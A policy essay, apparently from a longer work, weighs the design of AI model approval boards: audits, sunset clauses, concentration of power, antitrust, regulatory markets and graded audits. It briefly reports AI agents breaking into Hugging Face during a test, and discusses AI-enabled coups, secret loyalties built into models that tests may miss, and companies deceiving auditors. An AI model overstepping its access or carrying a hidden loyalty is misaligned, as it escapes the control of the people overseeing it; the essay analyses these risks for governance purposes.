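An audit can find errors that no single appeal would reveal. GAO's work on the pathogen panel is a good example, except that it came five years after the panel began. An AI board should have its first audit within a year. The auditors could give old cases to a second panel, examine the models that officials decided not to submit, and publish how many reviews ended in each outcome and how long they took.

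Auditors could also look for mistaken refusals, which usually go unnoticed. If a board refused a model and a company abroad released a similar one six months later, the auditors could see what people did with it. A year of useful work and no attacks would suggest that the board had been too cautious, but would not prove it, since the two models might differ in ways that mattered. Reviewers who expected this check would have a reason to worry about wrongly refusing a model as well as wrongly approving one.

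The consequences should fit the fault. A member who hid a financial interest should lose the seat, but one who made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly should not, because otherwise no sensible member would vote to approve a model. When audits show a repeated error, the best response is usually to change the standard or the tests. If the board stops reporting, De Mooy proposes notifying an inspector general or Congress, and putting the board's authority up for renewal if the lapses continue.

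Expiry dates can apply to a single restriction or to the board itself. *Economic Security and the Separation of Powers* proposes that tariffs and other trade restrictions a president imposes under economic security laws should end after 90 or 180 days unless Congress acts. Ninety days could be most of a frontier model's commercial life, so an emergency restriction like the one on Fable 5 might instead lapse after two weeks unless the board confirmed it with written reasons. Officials would have to justify the restriction again after the initial alarm had passed.

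The board's own mandate should last longer, perhaps four or five years, so that Congress has to look at the audits before renewing it. But the mandate could expire because Congress is busy with something else. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's order created, depends on a 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, those protections lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Congress has since renewed them for short periods. An approval board's statute would have to specify whether, during a similar lapse, developers could release any model they liked or had to wait for Congress.

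## Approval power as a concentration of power

A board that publishes its reasons, is audited and needs Congress to renew its mandate is accountable, but a few people would still decide which models everyone else may use. Power is concentrated when a small group controls something many others need, and nobody else can supply it or overrule the group in time. Even if a board justified every decision well for years, a president could then replace its members with loyalists, who would have the same veto.

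A review board's veto would have to be strong enough to stop some of the richest companies in the world, which would make it worth seizing. A legislature therefore has to consider the worst people who might one day control the board, as well as the experts it hopes to appoint.

### Domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains in *Republicanism* (1997) why such power matters even if nobody misuses it. He argues that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their choices at will, a condition he calls domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases for years, but he has to keep the master friendly, and the kindness could end at any time.

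Interference that follows rules is not necessarily domination. A tax office that applies published rates, and loses in court when it gets them wrong, interferes with taxpayers but not at will. A review board with a narrow legal standard, a deadline and an appeal would be similarly constrained. It would dominate developers if it could refuse a model for any reason it liked, or if the officials who enforced its limits answered to the same person as the board did.

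An unused veto can still do harm. American television stations need licences from the Federal Communications Commission. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating Watergate, President Nixon told aides that the paper's owner would have trouble renewing its stations' licences. A few months later, groups that included Nixon supporters challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The commission never took the licences away, but the company had to pay for a long defence and its share price fell sharply. Stations at that time renewed their licences every three years. An AI developer might need several approvals in one year, so it would have even more reason to avoid annoying anyone with influence over the board.

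### The critics' argument

The case against approval power has four steps:

1. Whoever controls approval controls access to the most capable models.
2. That person or group can use the control to favour one company, exclude another or censor what models say.
3. The rules against such misuse weaken under pressure, for instance in an emergency or under a government determined to stay in power.
4. The board may therefore create more danger than it prevents.

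The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tougher rules for technology companies, attributes the FDA's effectiveness to its control over entry to the market. The same control would let a corrupt review board ruin an AI developer.

Misuse of approval power would be hard to prove because evaluators can nearly always find another test to run. A board could approve a friendly company's model in a week and its rival's in two months, and give a technical reason for both. It could also censor a model by attaching a condition to approval, such as changing how the model answers questions about an election. China's filing system already makes approval depend on political content. The rules limiting a board could also weaken under pressure. In June 2026, the American government restricted two companies' models without any published standard, so a statute would have to restrain officials who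 have recently acted without such limits.

A small chance that someone seizes the board might be worth accepting if unreviewed models were very dangerous, so people who doubt that danger will find the critics' argument more persuasive. But some who take the danger seriously also agree with the critics. Dean Ball, who considers the catastrophic risks real, wrote in Hyperdimensional that bad outcomes are much more likely if only a narrow group has access to frontier AI, because that group would probably consist of people and institutions that are already powerful, including the federal government. *All Watched Over* (2026), published on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, predicts that AI will become far more intelligent than people and still rejects the idea that only the government and a few labs should have it.

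### Howard's warning and the case for resilience

Howard (2023) made an early and forceful version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a reply to Anderljung and colleagues' licensing proposal. He argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, whether it is a pen, a computer or an AI model. A regulator that insists on a guarantee can therefore only let the public use a restricted service, while the company keeps the full model. The company's staff can retrain the model, study how it works and use it to build the next one faster, so their advantage grows. Ambitious people would try to steal the model, or take jobs at the company or in the government department that makes the decisions. Howard concludes that a licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

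Howard argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That part of his case is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face during a test, well before any release of the system involved. Howard could reply that a test is a use, but rules on use would then have to apply inside the company.

He also argues that controls would leave a few companies with exclusive power, and that controls would fail because weights are easy to copy and people could train models together on their home computers. He reconciles these claims by saying that the rich would train their own models and the unscrupulous would steal them, which would leave law-abiding people worst off. Theft is plausible, but training a frontier model on volunteers' computers is much harder than he suggested.

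Howard would regulate high-risk uses instead, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect dangerous equipment. If benchtop DNA printers could make a pathogen, for example, he would secure the printers. He considers that a big job, but a smaller one than controlling the world's computers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor express a similar preference in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, before trying to keep the technology in few hands. For example, a model asked to write a marketing email lacks the information to identify the sender as a fraudster, but an email provider can check the sender and the links and filter the message. They also warn that restrictions leave society dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one would affect many users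 at once.

Like Castro's plan to repair insecure software, resilience works less well against a new pathogen. A government could build up defences and require approval at the same time, but the two conflict when defenders need a model that the board has refused. Ball adds that developers learn how to improve safeguards from large-scale use by real people. A board could let hospitals, banks and security firms use a model before everyone else, but whoever chose them would be granting a valuable favour.

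### Entrenchment and antitrust

Approval rules can also protect companies that are already ahead. On 15 September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes his reason: "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he described this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked for an antitrust exemption.

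Most proposals exempt small companies, which answers the objection for an ordinary start-up. But a start-up would lose the exemption just as it built a model good enough to compete with the leaders. If a review cost $20 million, it would take 0.04 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion, and 4 per cent at one with $500 million. A delay would probably hurt the smaller company even more, since it would have fewer other products to sell in the meantime.

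A month earlier, Ferguson had thought competition among developers of language models looked healthy, with new releases almost every week, and had worried more about chips, energy and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). His two statements are consistent, because a new barrier could damage a market that now works well. But if chips and power already limit the number of frontier developers, abolishing the board would not let many more companies enter the market.

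Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver" so that labs could discuss safety and slow down together. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one just to talk about safety. Several current and former antitrust officials quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also think existing law leaves enough room for such work. The closest official guidance, a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, reassures companies that share technical information about threats, but Mondaq cautions that it may not cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. A standards body would need such agreements to coordinate a slowdown, as Hassabis suggests it could.

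An antitrust exemption could remove a useful protection against the board. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their private telephone and wire connections to a nonmember securities dealer in Texas, and would not tell him why. The Supreme Court held that he could sue under antitrust law. A developer that an industry board had shut out without explanation might also want to sue. Congress could preserve that right by exempting only specified safety agreements and leaving decisions about individual companies open to challenge.

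Elon Musk has suggested that competing labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a contract to probe each other's commercially available models. Rivals have the skill and the incentive to find faults. If their findings could block a release, however, they would have an equally strong incentive to exaggerate those faults, and a new company would have to show its best work to the firms it hoped to overtake.

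Open-weight developers have a particular reason to object to review boards. Even a fair board would refuse their models more often, because reviewers have good reason to be stricter about weights that nobody can recall. More people would then depend on a few hosted services. Published weights limit the large companies' power, because no company can later cut off the people who hold them or quietly change the model. A legislature could reduce this effect by relaxing the standard for open-weight models once equally capable models had been in public use for some time without serious harm.

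Foreign developers would depend on a board their own governments did not choose, and an American administration could use slow reviews as a trade barrier. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" write the rules. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest in who writes the rules, as does nearly everyone who has proposed a standard.

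Licensing has served both censors and established businesses before. Under England's Licensing Act of 1662, books needed official approval before printing, and the Act tried to limit the country to about 20 master printers. The Stationers' Company, the trade's guild, helped search for illegal presses and profited from the lack of competition. The Act was temporary, and in 1695 the House of Commons declined to renew it, partly because of complaints about the guild's monopoly. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a similar safeguard, under which its framework would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is a long time in AI, but an expiry date would let opponents end a captured system by blocking its renewal instead of having to pass a law to abolish it.

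### Models that never leave the company

Suppose a company sells model A and has just finished model B, which is much better at breaking into computer networks. The board blocks B's release. The public still has only A, but unless the law covers internal deployment, the company's engineers can use B to write software, run experiments and build model C. If the board blocks C as well, the company's advantage over everyone else grows again, so a stricter board would make that advantage grow faster.

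This advantage is already considerable. Amodei writes that AI models produce most of the code at major AI companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies could acquire abilities once limited to states, including advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, without the democratic checks that apply to states. In one of its scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and begin using it to gain power for themselves.

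*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why a small group might succeed in seizing power with the help of AI. Anyone trying to seize power has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Their refusal would matter less if AI systems could do their work. The paper identifies several dangers: leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build a secret loyalty into a model that others later use, and a small group could have exclusive access to the abilities most useful in a coup. A veto over a model's release does nothing by itself about the first danger, and it can create the exclusive access that the paper warns about.

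A review board could help if it examined models before important internal use. Its evaluators might look for secret loyalties, although existing tests cannot reliably find a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. Approval could make a missed loyalty more dangerous, since an army or a ministry might trust the model because the board had certified it.

Several proposals would let outsiders see more of what happens inside companies. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) recommends basing rules on the developer's characteristics, so that a company's duties would not depend on releasing a particular model. ARI's blueprint would give the federal government regular, confidential information about how far companies have automated their own research. A Council on Foreign Relations proposal calls for long-term agreements that tie companies' funding of evaluation to evaluators' access, including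 to internal systems, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. These measures could reveal that an executive was using a secret model for private ends, but they would not by themselves stop it.

A board that refused a release could also set conditions for the company to keep the model. The company might have to log every use, require two people to authorise sensitive work, and let outside inspectors read the logs. Handing a copy to the government would be riskier, since Davidson and his co-authors consider heads of state possible coup leaders too. As a partial remedy for the state's advantage, Amodei suggests that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in the case.

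Requiring approval for internal deployment would close the gap more firmly, but the board could then decide which experiments a company's own researchers may run. That is a much larger power than control over sales, and it would give critics who already fear the board more reason for concern. Duties to keep logs and submit to inspection can cover all powerful internal models without requiring the board's consent for each use, so they are less dangerous if misused.

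### What a board would add to existing power

Supporters of approval reply that a few executives already decide who may use the most powerful models, and on what terms. Pettit's theory supports them, since he objects to domination by private people as well as by the state. Amodei, one of those executives, cites the East India Company as a private firm that took on the character of a state, and says that AI cannot safely be left entirely to either governments or companies.

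At present, a customer whom one company turns away can usually try another, and no single executive can keep every frontier model off the market, but a review board could. A board could also overcome the unilateralist's curse, in which the least worried developer decides for everyone. Approval therefore reduces the danger of a reckless release but increases the danger of a wrongful refusal.

Someone who seized control of the board could trade approval for favours. They could ask for early access for the security services, or for a change in a model's political answers, and a company facing an expensive delay might agree. There is a real limit to what a corrupt board could do by itself, because a veto would not let it order a company to make a cyberweapon, and it would have no data centre to run one.

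The board would also acquire secrets. The Council on Foreign Relations paper predicts that a body with pre-release access to every frontier lab would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Anyone who stole those secrets would gain far more than the board's power to veto a model. Evaluators could reduce the damage from a theft by testing models on the developers' own secure machines and never holding the weights.

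Finally, a legislature can confine the veto to a few named risks, such as Amodei's four, which makes censorship harder to justify. But *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, warns that when people treat AI as a single thing to govern, any risk can justify sweeping oversight. Of Amodei's four risks, automated research is the easiest to stretch in this way, because nearly every model that writes good code can speed up research. The statute should require a board that vetoes a model on this ground to name which of the other three risks the model would worsen and to present evidence of the connection.

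### Regulatory markets

The remaining option is to divide the authority. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose one way to do this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required results, such as a limit on a certain kind of harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete on price and method. The government would supervise the regulators and could revoke their licences. In a milder variant, joining would be voluntary, and developers who joined would receive some protection from lawsuits over users' misuse.

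If there were several regulators, a developer could avoid a corrupt or incompetent one, but it could just as easily avoid one that was right to reject its model. Regulators that need customers would also have the same reason to be lenient as the credit rating agencies.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators by checking results. This works for frequent harms, such as fraud, but poorly for catastrophes. Suppose the models that a careful regulator approves have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and those that a careless regulator approves have a 10 per cent chance. After three years, the careless regulator would have a 73 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 97 per cent for the careful one. The government would usually see two clean records and might renew both licences.

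An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better safeguard. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. For about half of the factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories then polluted less.

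AI evaluators could work under the same rules, though repeating a test of a model's abilities is harder than remeasuring smoke. Random assignment would keep several evaluators in business without letting developers choose among them, but it would remove most of the competition that Hadfield and Clark hope will produce better methods. It also would not protect evaluators from the government. They would all need licences from the same agency, and a president who controlled that agency could threaten them all at once. Truth on the Market refers to "illusions of independence" when discussing such verifiers, and their dependence on a common licensor justifies the phrase.

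### Graded audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private auditors who would examine a whole company, including its internal deployment, its security against theft and how its executives make safety decisions, as well as the models it sells. The auditors would not need a veto, because investors, insurers and government buyers would read their reports and decide for themselves whether to deal with the company. This spreads the power to penalise the company among many institutions.

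The paper grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and assess more of the organisation. The third requires still less trust in the company, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by it. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

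Readers could tell from a grade how much an audit could have missed. Grading also shows that today's audits could do little about the worst case, in which executives plan to use a secret model to gain power. Those executives would deceive their auditors, and an auditor at the first level might approve the company in good faith.

To stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, the paper recommends standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would discourage careless work, but it would bring back a single body whose capture could affect the whole system.

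The threat of losing accreditation is also weak if there are very few auditors. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four large accounting firms left after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, admitted that it had helped clients evade taxes. Prosecutors agreed not to take the firm to trial if it met their conditions, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared that a conviction would destroy KPMG and leave only three large firms. AI auditing firms could become similarly hard to punish if only three or four are capable of the work.

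### Separating standards, equipment and testing

The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would divide the work by function. One body would write the standards, an engineering consortium would maintain shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. It suggests pairing the RAND Corporation, which has long experience with classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. A small group with security clearances could share intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them.

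Others would separate some of the same functions. A proposal in Lawfare would split CAISI, moving the evaluation of frontier models to a new supervisor within the Commerce Department and leaving standards with the government's existing standards institute. The Cato Institute (2026) describes a system in which independent technical organisations develop and regularly update the evaluation standards.

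Under such a system, an official who wanted to block one company's model would have to change a standard that applied to every company, or persuade the testers to report a result that others with the same equipment might fail to reproduce. Either would be easier to notice than a biased vote in a closed meeting. But whoever decides what happens to a model that fails would still hold the veto, so that office would need its own protection.

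Separation also gives an intruder more places to interfere. Suppose each body has a 10 per cent chance of falling under improper control within some period. If three bodies handle successive stages and any one of them can distort the result, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 27 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. The intruder would gain less from controlling one of these bodies than from controlling an all-powerful board. The honest bodies might also expose the problem, but only if they were able and willing to check each other's work.

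Requiring two separately appointed panels to agree on a refusal would protect developers better. The chance that both were corrupt would be 1 per cent, and a single corrupt panel could not block a model. But with two of the five-member panels from the earlier example, the chance that a dangerous model is approved would rise from about 16 to about 30 per cent, because either panel could approve it alone. If the same president could dismiss the members of both panels, the second would add little protection against him while still making it easier for dangerous models to get through.
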